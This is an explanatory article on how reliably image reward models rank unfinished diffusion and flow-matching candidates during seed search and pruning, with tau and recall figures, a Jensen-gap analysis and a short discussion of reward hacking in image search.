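# How reliably reward models judge unfinished generations during search

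## What does a search ask of a reward model before generation is finished?

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The quality of the picture depends a good deal on the starting noise, so a simple way to get better pictures from an existing generator is to make several for the same prompt and keep the best. Each of these outputs, finished or not, is a candidate. To choose among candidates without asking a person every time, researchers use a reward model, a network trained to give an output a score that stands in for human preference or another measure of quality.

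A search that finishes twenty pictures and keeps one uses 95% of its computation on pictures it discards. It could instead score the candidates partway, drop the weak ones and use the saved computation to try more starting points. But that helps only if the early scores put the candidates in roughly the order they would have at the end, and the usual reward models were trained on finished pictures.

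### What image reward models learned from

Three reward models appear in most experiments on this subject: ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score). Each is a network that was first trained to relate images to captions and then fine-tuned on human judgements.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank between four and nine images for each prompt. The rankings covered 8,878 prompts and gave 136,892 pairs with a better and a worse member. The reward model $f$ takes a prompt $T$ and an image $x$ and returns a single number, and training minimises

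$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(f(T, x_{\text{better}}) - f(T, x_{\text{worse}})\big)\big].$$

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences from people who wanted the images for themselves. Users of a web app typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. PickScore, the paper's reward model, encodes the prompt and the image as separate vectors and multiplies their inner product by a learned constant to get the score. It is trained on 583,747 such examples to make the two images' scores match the user's choice.

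Both losses depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change either loss. An ImageReward score of 1.2 therefore means little by itself. Training shapes how the model ranks images for the same prompt, which is what a search needs.

That order is only moderately accurate, even on finished images. On held-out prompts, PickScore scored 70.5% for agreement with users' choices, with half a point given when only one of the two called a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% and human experts 68.0%, though the experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind. ImageReward reached 65.1% on its own test set.

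Annotators judged finished images because, according to Xu and colleagues, people cannot mark a correct preference until denoising is complete. Later datasets are larger, but their annotators also judged finished images. The dataset behind *HPSv3* (2025), a successor to HPS, holds 1.08 million text-image pairs, including real photographs and outputs from newer generators.

### How noise becomes a picture

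Most current image generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. The large ones usually work on a latent, a compressed array of numbers that represents an image, and a separate decoder network turns the finished latent into pixels. To train such a generator, researchers mix noise at many different strengths into the latents of real images and teach a network to separate the two. Generation starts from a latent of pure noise, called the seed, and each denoising step uses the network to remove a little of the noise. The latents between the seed and the final clean latent are called noisy latents.

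Adding denoising steps to a diffusion model brings little further gain after the first few dozen. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses extra computation to search over the noise instead.

The arithmetic is simplest for flow matching. In the variant that *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) develops, a straight line connects data and noise. Write $x_0$ for the clean latent, $\epsilon$ for the noise and $t$ for the noise level, which runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0:

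$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon.$$

Along this line the latent moves at the constant velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, where $c$ is the prompt, learns to predict that velocity from the noisy latent alone. To get from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the sampler takes what numerical analysts call an Euler step:

$$x_s = x_t - (t-s)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

Each such step costs one evaluation of the network, as *StocBench* (2026) notes of the same method. Setting $s = 0$ jumps all the way to the end in one go, and the result is the clean estimate, the generator's one-step guess at the finished image:

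$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

Some papers define the velocity as running from noise to data, which changes the minus sign to a plus. Diffusion models also yield a clean estimate, usually by predicting the noise and subtracting it. Papers also call the clean estimate the Tweedie estimate, the Euler estimate or the posterior mean. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, point out that the sampler already computes everything the estimate needs, so computing the estimate takes no extra call to the generator.

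The clean estimate approximates the mean, $\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]$, of all the clean images that could have led to the same noisy latent, because the network is trained on squared error. This mean is a blur of many images early in the process and close to a single image late in it. At pure noise, an ideal network would return the average of all images the prompt allows, regardless of the seed.

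A deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and adds no randomness along the way, so the seed fixes the final image. A stochastic sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) and adds fresh noise as it runs, so one noisy latent can lead to many different images. The two samplers take different paths, but in the ideal case they draw from the same distribution of finished images, according to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026).

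With a stochastic sampler, a search can branch by continuing a promising noisy latent several times with different noise and keeping the best continuation. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, treat the whole sampling process as a series of decisions about which noise to inject, with a reward only at the end. With a deterministic sampler, copies of a noisy latent all end in the same image, so the search is limited to finding the starting noise that leads to the highest-scoring image, which is called seed search.

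Flow-matching models usually sample deterministically, and switching them to stochastic sampling can lower the rewards their outputs receive. Yu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this on Flux.1-dev, a large flow-matching model, in *Rethinking Test-Time Scaling for Generative Flow Matching Models*. A stochastic sampler with 105 steps still produced lower rewards than the deterministic one with 35. This result is from the later of the paper's two versions, which contain different experiments. The search method is called TTSnap in the first version, from November 2025, and DOG-Trim in the later one.

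### Best-of-N and pruning

Best-of-N, the simplest seed search, draws N seeds, denoises them all to the end, decodes and scores the results, and returns the image with the highest score. A finished candidate's score is its final reward. The images it selects can also appeal to people. When Kirstain and colleagues varied both the noise and the wording of the prompt and used PickScore to select an image, human raters preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

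Pruning changes the procedure by dropping low-scoring candidates before they are complete. With a deterministic sampler it goes as follows.

1. Draw N seeds and denoise all of them to a first checkpoint, for instance step 6 of 20.
2. Compute the clean estimate of every candidate and decode it into pixels.
3. Score the decoded estimates with the reward model.
4. Keep a fixed fraction with the highest scores and drop the rest.
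5. Denoise the survivors to the next checkpoint and repeat from step 2. After the last denoising step, score the finished images and return the best.

The survivors carry on from their noisy latents. The clean estimate serves only for scoring, and the search discards it afterwards.

Let $T$ be the number of denoising steps, $s_1 < \dots < s_K$ the checkpoints, and $a_1, \dots, a_K$ the fractions kept at each. The number of candidates alive after checkpoint $k$ is $N_k = N a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$, with $N_0 = N$. Setting $s_0 = 0$ and $s_{K+1} = T$, the total cost is

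$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{K} N_k\big[(s_{k+1}-s_k)\,c_{\text{step}} + c_{\text{decode}} + c_{\text{reward}}\big].$$

With no checkpoints the formula gives the cost of best-of-N.

The TTSnap version of the paper by Yu and colleagues gives compute figures for Flux in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations: 9.93 for a denoising step, 1.24 for a decoding and 0.19 for a call to PickScore. At 20 steps, a complete candidate takes $20 \times 9.93 + 1.24 + 0.19$, or about 200 TFLOPs, so a budget of 4,000 TFLOPs is enough for 20 candidates.

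Suppose the search prunes once, after step 6, and keeps 30% of candidates, the default in that version. Each candidate takes about 61 TFLOPs up to and including its first score. Finishing a survivor takes another 140, which averages 42 per starting candidate. The total is about 103 TFLOPs per starting candidate, so the same 4,000 TFLOPs are enough for roughly 38 of them.

Other schedules balance the same quantities differently. The DOG-Trim version runs for 35 steps and keeps half of the candidates after every seventh step. By the formula, it starts about 15 candidates with the compute needed for six complete images. Guimarães and Perona start with eight seeds, cut to four a quarter of the way through and to two at the halfway point, which takes the same number of denoising steps as finishing four.

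On Flux, one check takes about a seventh as much compute as a denoising step. On SDXL, an older diffusion model with a heavier decoder, decoding alone takes 4.97 TFLOPs, compared with 5.98 for a denoising step, so every check uses most of a step's compute. The overhead in wall-clock time can still be small. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a flow-matching model like Flux, Guimarães and Perona measured 36.0 seconds for best-of-4, 37.6 for pruning from eight seeds and 71.7 for best-of-8. Pruning needed about 5 GiB more peak memory than best-of-4.

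All of this assumes a reward model that takes little compute to run. Multimodal language models have become a common choice for scoring images, according to *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026). They also need decoded pixels, and they take substantial compute on top of the decoding, so checking dozens of unfinished candidates with one could cancel the savings.

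### Why the order matters more than the score

The benefit of those 18 extra candidates depends on how well the early score predicts the final reward. Suppose the final rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of 20 draws is then on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 38 is 2.14 above it. If pruning never drops the eventual winner, the search averages 2.14 with the same compute as 20 full generations. If the early score is uninformative, the search finishes about 11 random candidates and averages 1.59, which is worse than not pruning. So pruning with an early score that carries some real information can still do worse than best-of-N.

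Pruning needs rank agreement, meaning that the order of candidates by early score matches their order by final reward within one prompt. The early scores can still be wrong in absolute terms. If every clean estimate scored two points below its finished image, the search would keep the same candidates. A pair whose order flips is a ranking inversion. Many inversions are harmless, such as those between two candidates that both survive or both drop out. The harmful ones push the candidate that would have had the highest final reward below the cut, and the search cannot recover it later.

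Reward models are trained on pictures that annotators compared, and none of those pictures resembled a decoded clean estimate from step 6, which lacks the fine detail of a finished image. This is a problem because the reward model still returns a score for the estimate. Xu and colleagues followed ImageReward scores along 40 denoising steps and could generally tell good candidates from bad only after about step 30, when there was little computation left to save.

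### The ideal early score

The quantity a search would like to have at a checkpoint is the value function, the expected final reward of an unfinished candidate given its present state:

$$V(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0) \mid x_t\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward model and the expectation runs over all the ways in which the sampler might finish. With a stochastic sampler even a perfect value function leaves some uncertainty, because noise still to come will affect the result. With a deterministic sampler there is only one way to finish. The expectation reduces to the final reward itself, and ranking by the value function would make no mistakes. The information is all there in the noisy latent; the difficulty is extracting it without doing the remaining steps.

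*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes two standard ways to approximate the value function during generation. One is to finish the candidate, several times if the sampler is stochastic, and average the rewards. This is accurate but defeats the purpose of pruning, since a single completion from step 6 of 20 costs the 14 steps that the search hoped to avoid. The other is to score the clean estimate, as pruning does. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) writes this as a swap of reward and expectation:

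$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0) \mid x_t\big] \approx r\big(\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t]\big).$$

The left side is the average reward of the possible finished images, and the right side is the reward of their average. The two would be equal if $r$ were linear, but a deep network is not. The gap tends to be widest where the possible images differ most. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) reports that value estimates of this kind are close to random at high noise, even for a toy model with two-dimensional data.

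The swap and the unfamiliar input are separate sources of error. The swap would introduce error even if the reward model scored blurry images accurately, and making the swap exact would still leave the model with unfamiliar input to score. A network trained to predict $V(x_t)$ from the unfinished candidate could in principle avoid both problems.

Half-written text poses the same problem. A search over a language model's answers can save computation by dropping some of them before they are finished, but the reward models that score them were usually trained on complete answers. A partial answer is at least readable, though the words that determine its quality may not have been written yet.

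### Reward hacking

Even a perfect value function would predict only the final reward, which is itself a proxy for image quality. Reward hacking means raising the reward-model score without improving that quality. Any search is prone to it, because picking the highest-scoring image from many favours images that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. A larger pool gives the search more chances to find overrated images, and pruning is meant to enlarge the pool.

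Ma and colleagues encountered this with plain best-of-N. They searched for images that a classifier assigned most confidently to the intended category. The recognisability scores improved, but the selected images grew more and more alike, because the classifier scored each image separately and did not measure variety across the set. They call this "verifier hacking", since the search literature calls the scoring model a verifier.

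Guimarães and Perona provide a clearer case because they also collected human judgments. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, they compared best-of-4 with DSearch, a tree search that branches during generation, using ImageReward to guide both at the same computing budget. DSearch scored higher on ImageReward, 0.783 to 0.655. But when annotators judged whether 553 images from each method matched their prompts, they accepted 51.4% of the DSearch images and 59.4% of the best-of-4 images. On SDXL, DSearch again scored higher on ImageReward, 1.186 to 1.098, but had a lower acceptance rate, 64.9% to 68.2%. Guimarães and Perona suspect that repeatedly intervening during generation causes this reversal, and argue that choosing among seeds is less prone to it because it leaves each trajectory unchanged.

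## How often do early rankings of images agree with the final ones?

Several groups have measured rank agreement for image generators, but they use different measures. The simplest one counts pairs. Twenty candidates for one prompt form 190 pairs. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs that keep their order, $C$, with the number of inversions, $D$:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Unrelated scores give 0 on average. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.258 therefore means 37% of pairs are in the wrong order, compared with an average of 50% for random scores.

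Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. With $n$ candidates and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s rank by early score and its rank by final reward. It runs over the same range as tau, but the squaring gives more weight to candidates that move a long way. The two numbers are not interchangeable. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.258 goes with a rho of about 0.38.

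Neither measure gives special weight to the top candidate, which is the one a search is meant to return. Pruning recall is the probability that the search keeps the candidate with the highest final reward. In the DOG-Trim version of their paper, Yu and colleagues average this probability evenly over retention fractions from 0.1 to 0.9. Pruning by a random score keeps the best candidate with a probability equal to the fraction kept, so the average expected by chance is 0.5, and a recall of 0.7 is only 40% of the way from chance to a perfect 1.0.

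### One prompt at a time

A search only compares candidates for the same prompt. A correlation between early and final scores that pools candidates from many prompts also reflects differences between prompts, so it is usually higher than the correlation within a single prompt. Suppose one prompt is easy for the generator and its four images all score well, while another is hard and its four images all score badly. The correlation across all eight images can be high even if the early scores rank the four images for each prompt in the wrong order.

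| Prompt | Early scores | Final rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.1, 1.3 |
| Hard | −0.9, −0.8, −0.7, −0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 |

Within each prompt, three of the six pairs are in the wrong order, so tau is 0, and rho is also 0. Keeping the two candidates with the highest early scores would discard the best image for both prompts. Pooling all eight candidates gives a tau of 0.57, a rho of 0.76 and an ordinary correlation between the scores of 0.95, but this agreement comes entirely from the gap between the easy prompt and the hard one.

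The problem grows with the number of prompts. A test set of 100 prompts with 20 images each contains about two million pairs of images, and fewer than 1% of them are pairs for the same prompt. A pooled correlation then mostly measures how well early scores differ between easy and hard prompts. This matters especially for reward models, because their training lets the overall level of the scores vary between prompts.

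Computing the correlation separately for each prompt and averaging the results avoids this problem, as Yu and colleagues do in the TTSnap version. Guimarães and Perona plot correlations between early and final rewards that rise quickly and stay high, but they don't state whether these are within-prompt or pooled, so it is hard to interpret how high they are. Their comparison of reward models is more useful. At most points in the process, ImageReward's early scores correlate better with its final scores than HPS's early scores do with HPS's final scores.

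### How agreement grows during generation

The TTSnap version of the paper by Yu and colleagues has the most detailed measurements. They used the original ImageReward to score decoded clean estimates from Flux, with 20 denoising steps, 200 prompts and 80 images per prompt.

| After step (of 20) | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.099 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.271 | 36% |
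| 6 | 0.370 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.513 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.622 | 19% |
| 12 | 0.709 | 15% |
| 15 | 0.811 | 9% |

After the first step, the early ranking is useless. The average tau is 0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero because chance alone would typically move it by about 0.005 with this many images. Tau rises by about 0.1 per step around steps 5 and 6, then more slowly. At step 6, the pruning point in the previous section's example, almost a third of pairs are still in the wrong order. After step 15, with three quarters of the denoising done, nearly one in ten pairs is still in the wrong order.

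These images came from Flux with NegToMe, a technique that makes the candidates for a prompt more varied. Very different images are presumably easier to rank than near-duplicates, so ordinary Flux samples might show somewhat lower agreement.

Separate measurements for the DOG-Trim version use 35 steps, 100 prompts and 20 images per prompt. They cover the generators Flux, SD3-Medium (a smaller flow-matching model) and SDXL.

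| Generator | After step | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 7 | 0.258 | 37% | 0.712 |
| Flux | 14 | 0.521 | 24% | 0.863 |
| Flux | 21 | 0.693 | 15% | 0.944 |
| SD3-Medium | 7 | 0.253 | 37% | 0.637 |
| SD3-Medium | 14 | 0.535 | 23% | 0.833 |
| SD3-Medium | 21 | 0.708 | 15% | 0.927 |
| SDXL | 7 | 0.274 | 36% | 0.679 |
| SDXL | 14 | 0.463 | 27% | 0.799 |
| SDXL | 21 | 0.591 | 20% | 0.888 |

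The DOG-Trim version does not name the reward model behind these figures. Its experiments use ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2.1, any of which could have produced them. Two of the three Flux values are close to the TTSnap figures for ImageReward at the same fraction of the steps (0.521 against 0.513 at 40%, and 0.693 against 0.709 at 60%), but the values at 20% are further apart (0.258 against 0.168). The similarity suggests that the reward model may be ImageReward, but it is not strong enough evidence to cite the table as a result about ImageReward.

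Flux, SD3-Medium and SDXL have nearly the same tau at step 7. SDXL then improves more slowly, and a fifth of its pairs are still in the wrong order at step 21. Recall differs more at step 7. The best candidate is more likely to be kept on Flux, where recall is 0.712, than on SD3-Medium, where it is 0.637. With only 100 prompts, some of that gap could be chance.

Guimarães and Perona directly measured how often the best candidate survives each of the two cuts in their search. With ImageReward scores, cutting from eight candidates to four at 25% of the way through generation kept the eventual best about 80% of the time. Cutting from four to two at the halfway point kept it about 90% of the time. Random cuts would keep it 50% of the time in each case. If the two cuts failed independently, the best of the eight seeds would survive both about 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random cuts.

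These survival rates look much better than the pair counts because the eventual winner usually beats most other candidates by a clear margin, and a noisy score ranks two candidates correctly more often when they differ a lot. Many of the inverted pairs are probably between candidates of similar quality.

### Some prompts are much harder than others

An average over prompts hides a lot of variation. The GenEval benchmark has prompts that ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, and an object detector checks whether the finished image has them. On these prompts, *Navigating the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (2025) tracked Spearman's rho between early and final rewards for two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0. For prompts about position, such as one object to the left of another, the correlation stayed low throughout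 generation.

All the figures so far compare a reward model's early scores with its own final ones. That is the right comparison for pruning, but the final score can itself be wrong. *Keystone* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead compared reward model scores with labels from GenEval's detector. The study generated eight candidates per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and took every pair in which the detector marked one finished image correct and the other incorrect. It then measured how often a reward model scored the correct candidate higher, first from the clean estimate at step 8 of 40 and then from the finished image. Random guessing would pick the correct candidate 50% of the time.

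| Prompt asks for | ImageReward, step 8 | ImageReward, finished | HPS v2.1, step 8 | HPS v2.1, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A count | 52% | 72% | 66% | 77% |
| A colour | 52% | 63% | 50% | 64% |
| A position | 57% | 66% | 52% | 52% |

At step 8, ImageReward performs close to chance on counts and colours. HPS v2.1 retains more of its ability to judge counts, but none of its ability to judge colours. On positions, HPS v2.1 is near chance even with the finished image, doing no better than 52%. For prompts that ask for two different objects, ImageReward scores 61% at step 8 and HPS v2.1 scores 58%. When the prompt gives each of two objects its own colour, they score 48% and 51%.

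These results are compatible with the more encouraging tau values. Suppose an early score agrees with the final one on 63% of pairs (a tau of about 0.25), and the final score is right on 66% of them. If the two kinds of error are independent, the early score is right on only about 54%. So an early score can help predict the final reward and still be little better than chance at identifying which image follows the prompt.

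The estimate sometimes contains the information that seems to be missing. When Fan and colleagues had a multimodal model answer specific questions about the same step-8 estimates, such as whether there were exactly four bananas, it put 86% of the counting pairs in the right order.

### Ranking seeds with a one-step model

A search could rank the seeds with a generator that needs less compute, instead of running the large generator through its early steps. Developers often release a distilled version of a large generator, trained to produce comparable images in one to four steps. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether the distilled version ranks seeds in the same order as the full model.

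For each of 100 prompts, Kim and Lee drew 32 noises and ran both models from each one, the distilled model for one step and the full model for 28 or 50, depending on the generator. They scored both sets of images and, for each prompt, computed Spearman's rho between the two rankings. Eight of the eleven scores are simple statistics computed from the pixels, such as brightness, contrast and edge density. The three learned scores, which they call semantic, are the similarity between image and prompt according to CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), a predictor of aesthetic ratings, and ImageReward.

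The table gives the average rho for some of these scores. SDXL appears twice because Kim and Lee tested two distilled versions of it, SDXL-Turbo and one made with the DMD2 method.

| Score | Flux | SD3.5 Large | SDXL (Turbo) | SDXL (DMD2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.557 | 0.804 | 0.337 | 0.553 |
| Contrast | 0.314 | 0.410 | 0.095 | 0.159 |
| Edge density | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.145 | 0.079 |
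| CLIP similarity | 0.095 | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| ImageReward | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.016 | −0.006 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

For every pair of models, all eight statistics have a higher rho than any of the three learned scores. Rho reaches 0.80 for brightness but never exceeds 0.12 for a learned score. In a separate run, using four steps instead of one barely raised rho for ImageReward, from 0.099 to 0.104 on Flux and from 0.136 to 0.159 on SD3.5.

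Even this weak correlation helps a little. Kim and Lee also took 32 seeds on Flux and picked the one whose image from the four-step distilled model had the highest ImageReward score. The full model's image from that seed scored 0.460 on average, compared with 0.239 for the first seed in the pool and 1.233 for the best of the 32. Ranking with the distilled model therefore achieved about 22% of the possible gain. With CLIP similarity, it achieved about 6%.

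The gap between brightness and the other scores doesn't seem to come from the prompts. Kim and Lee filled templates with random words, and some of the resulting prompts make little sense, for example "a bird colored 3 with book 2". A score for how well an image matches such a prompt could be mostly noise. However, the gap was just as large when they repeated the measurement on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 100 prompts from another project, which read like real requests. Rho was 0.823 for brightness, 0.001 for ImageReward and −0.010 for CLIP similarity.

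In a further control, Kim and Lee tested where the agreement on statistics comes from by running the full, undistilled model for one step on 12 prompts with 32 noises each and comparing the results with the model's own finished images. For brightness, rho was 0.68 on Flux and 0.91 on SD3.5 Large, higher than the distilled model's 0.53 and 0.85 on the same noises. The mean of the raw noise did not predict brightness reliably on either model, so the first step determines much of the brightness ranking. Distillation helped with finer properties such as edge density, where rho rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on Flux and from 0.06 to 0.24 on SD3.5.

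This control covers only the eight statistics, so it doesn't show whether one undistilled step would rank seeds any better by ImageReward. The TTSnap figures strongly suggest that it would not for Flux, where tau was 0.008 after the first step. Early images therefore show how bright a seed's final image will be relative to the others, but not how a reward model will rank it.

The main ProxySearch result, though, is only indirect evidence about pruning. The distilled model produces a different picture from the same noise, whereas pruning scores an earlier state of a picture that the search may go on to finish. Low agreement between two models therefore doesn't show how well the clean estimate ranks candidates at step 10 or 15. The order of seeds also doesn't carry over between unrelated generators. When Flux and SD3.5 Large started from identical noise, rho for brightness was only 0.26, and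 the other seven statistics showed almost no agreement.

Because of this split, Kim and Lee use the distilled model only for the properties it can rank. Their search renders 64 noises in one step each, keeps the eight whose brightness and contrast are closest to a requested target, finishes those with the full model, and returns the one with the best semantic score. On Flux, the search took 16% more denoising steps than finishing eight candidates without this selection, and it reduced the average distance from the target from 0.302 to 0.233. GenEval accuracy was 82.5% with the search and 81.6% without it, a difference within random variation. In smaller tests with 50 prompts, accuracy dropped by four points on SD3.5 Large and by two on SDXL.

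### Swapped pairs or a reversed ranking?

Early scores from unmodified reward models start out uninformative and become informative, but they never reliably reverse the final order. The term "ranking inversion" can suggest a full reversal, with the best candidates scoring lowest early on. That would produce a clearly negative tau, and none of the averages for these models is clearly negative. The lowest tau is 0.008 in the TTSnap figures and 0.253 in the DOG-Trim table. The few negative values of rho in ProxySearch are within sampling error of zero. A search could easily exploit a reliable reversal by keeping the candidates with the lowest scores.

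In ProxySearch, an average rho near zero is unlikely to come from a mix of prompts with a good early order and prompts with a reversed one, at least in the one-step comparison, because rho varied across prompts about as much as it would by chance. For ImageReward, the standard deviation of rho across prompts was between 0.16 and 0.20, compared with 0.18 for unrelated rankings of 32 items. On Flux, where rho averaged 0.116, roughly a quarter of prompts probably had a negative rho, but chance is enough to explain them.

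However, pairs in the reverse of their final order are common at every early checkpoint, and some stay reversed for several steps. Fan and colleagues followed two candidates for the prompt "a photo of four bananas", only one of which ended with the right number. ImageReward scored the wrong one higher at every recorded step up to step 8 of 40, while the HPS v2.1 ranking switched back and forth. Tau counts such pairs but does not show whether they have anything in common, so its average can be positive even if an early score consistently underrates one kind of image.

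## Why can the ranking of unfinished images invert?

An error that is the same for every candidate leaves the ranking intact, so inversions come from errors that differ between candidates. Suppose candidate A ends with the higher final reward, so that $r_A > r_B$, and write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for each candidate's early score minus its final reward. The early ranking puts B first when

$$e_B - e_A > r_A - r_B.$$

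The difference between two images' scores is often small. In the TTSnap version of their paper, Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.474 for ImageReward scores on Flux, which they use to gauge how much images for the same prompt vary. If the scores were normally distributed, half of all pairs would differ by less than about 0.45. An error of half a point that affects one kind of image but not another would then invert the ranking of many pairs.

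### The reward of an average image

Scoring the clean estimate gives the reward of an average image, while the search wants the average reward of the possible images. The difference is called the Jensen gap, after an inequality about averages of curved functions. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] - r(\mathbb{E}[x_0]),$$

with both expectations taken over the clean images that remain possible.

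A toy case shows how the gap inverts a ranking. Let an image be a single number $x$ with reward $x^2$. Candidate A will end at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and candidate B will end at 0.5.

| Candidate | Possible endings | Clean estimate | Early score | Expected final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 or +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A search that keeps one candidate keeps B, although A is certain to end with four times the reward. A could end as either of two images, but both earn 1. A's estimate is 0, an ending it will never reach. For example, A might be a dog that could still end up on the left or on the right, so its estimate shows two faint dogs. B might be a mediocre dog already fixed in the middle.

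The size of the gap depends on how sharply the reward curves and on how much is still open. *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026) proves a bound for smooth rewards. If $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the reward can change, the gap is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\operatorname{Cov}[x_0 \mid x_t],$$

where the trace of the covariance adds up the variances of all the numbers in the image. For the reward $x^2$, $L$ is 2. Candidate A has variance 1, so the bound is 1, and A's gap is exactly that large. Candidate B has no variance and no gap. As the noise falls, the possible images converge and the gap vanishes, as *VaLoP* (2026) also notes.

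The estimate is too low for undecided candidates when the reward curves upwards, like $x^2$, and too high when it curves downwards. A reward model probably gives two superimposed pictures a lower score than either picture alone, so undecided candidates would tend to be scored too low, but this is a guess about how reward models behave between realistic images.

The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this error is not statistical, so averaging over more samples doesn't reduce it. A deterministic sampler doesn't remove it either, because the estimate averages over all the images compatible with the latent, including those the sampler will not produce from it.

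To see this, suppose that −1 and +1 are the only images in the training data and are equally common. With the flow-matching formula from the first section, the exact clean estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-t)\,x_t}{t^2}\right).$$

A deterministic sampler will carry a latent of 0.5 at noise level 0.9 to +1, since by symmetry no path crosses zero. But the clean estimate, which is the mean of the possible clean images, is only 0.06, so the reward $x^2$ gives it 0.004 instead of 1. At noise level 0.5, the same latent value has an estimate of 0.76 and scores 0.58. Real generators add further error because, as *Diffusion Tree Sampling* notes, they only approximate this mean.

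The gap certainly exists, but it is unclear how many of the inversions on real images it causes. One indirect test is to replace the single jump to the end with several short deterministic steps, which land closer to an image the generator would produce. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for higher rewards. Their method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, scores the expected final image at every denoising step and credits each step with the change in score. They settled on five short steps per estimate and write that one to three gave noisy rewards that hurt training. But when they compared two, five and eight short steps directly, training went about equally well with all three. If averaging caused most of the error in the scores, going from two steps to eight should have helped more,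 although training success is only a loose measure of how well the scores rank candidates.

### Pictures unlike any in the training data

Even if the clean estimate predicted the layout perfectly, it would still lack fine detail, and the reward models were trained on finished images. In TTSnap, Yu and colleagues attribute the inconsistent rankings to this missing detail. Missing detail can invert a ranking only if it lowers the scores of some kinds of image more than others.

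In the DOG-Trim version of the paper, Yu and colleagues report that reward models trained on clean images favour early estimates that look cartoonish and have strong edges. This is plausible because a cartoon's flat areas and bold outlines make its estimate look nearly finished early on, while a photograph of the same subject is still a blur. The photograph would then score too low until its texture appears, and a search that pruned before then would drop good photographs and keep weaker cartoons.

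The bias towards strong edges is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is a set of example images. Yu and colleagues do not measure how common the bias is or how much it raises scores. Examples can show that a reward model sometimes ranks a cartoonish estimate too high, but not that strong edges are the reason or that this happens for most prompts. A simple, direct test could use data that such a study already collects. It would compute the edge strength of every early estimate and check, within each prompt, whether the candidates with the strongest edges lose rank by the end.

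There is firmer evidence that reward models misjudge early estimates in some way. In the counting test by Fan and colleagues, ImageReward failed to use information that a multimodal model extracted from the same early estimates. Noise doesn't explain all of that failure, because ImageReward also made many counting mistakes on the finished images. The test provides no evidence about edges or style.

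Some reward models are also biased toward certain styles in finished images. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) describes how HPS v2.1 gives inflated scores to glossy, overly smooth images. In one example, the prompt asks for a minimalist picture and the generator returns an oily, over-rendered one, which a human rater scores low and HPS v2.1 scores high. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the HPS v2.1 score.

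A bias like this can cause inversions only if its effect changes during generation. If a candidate is glossy at both step 6 and step 20, HPS v2.1 overrates it both times and the order stays the same. Inversions arise when a candidate looks glossier early than it will when finished. This could happen often, because clean estimates are smooth until the fine texture appears, and it would be hard to distinguish from the bias that Yu and colleagues describe. Comparing early scores with final ones would show how much the effect changes, but neither paper reports this comparison for individual styles.

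### Layout settles before texture

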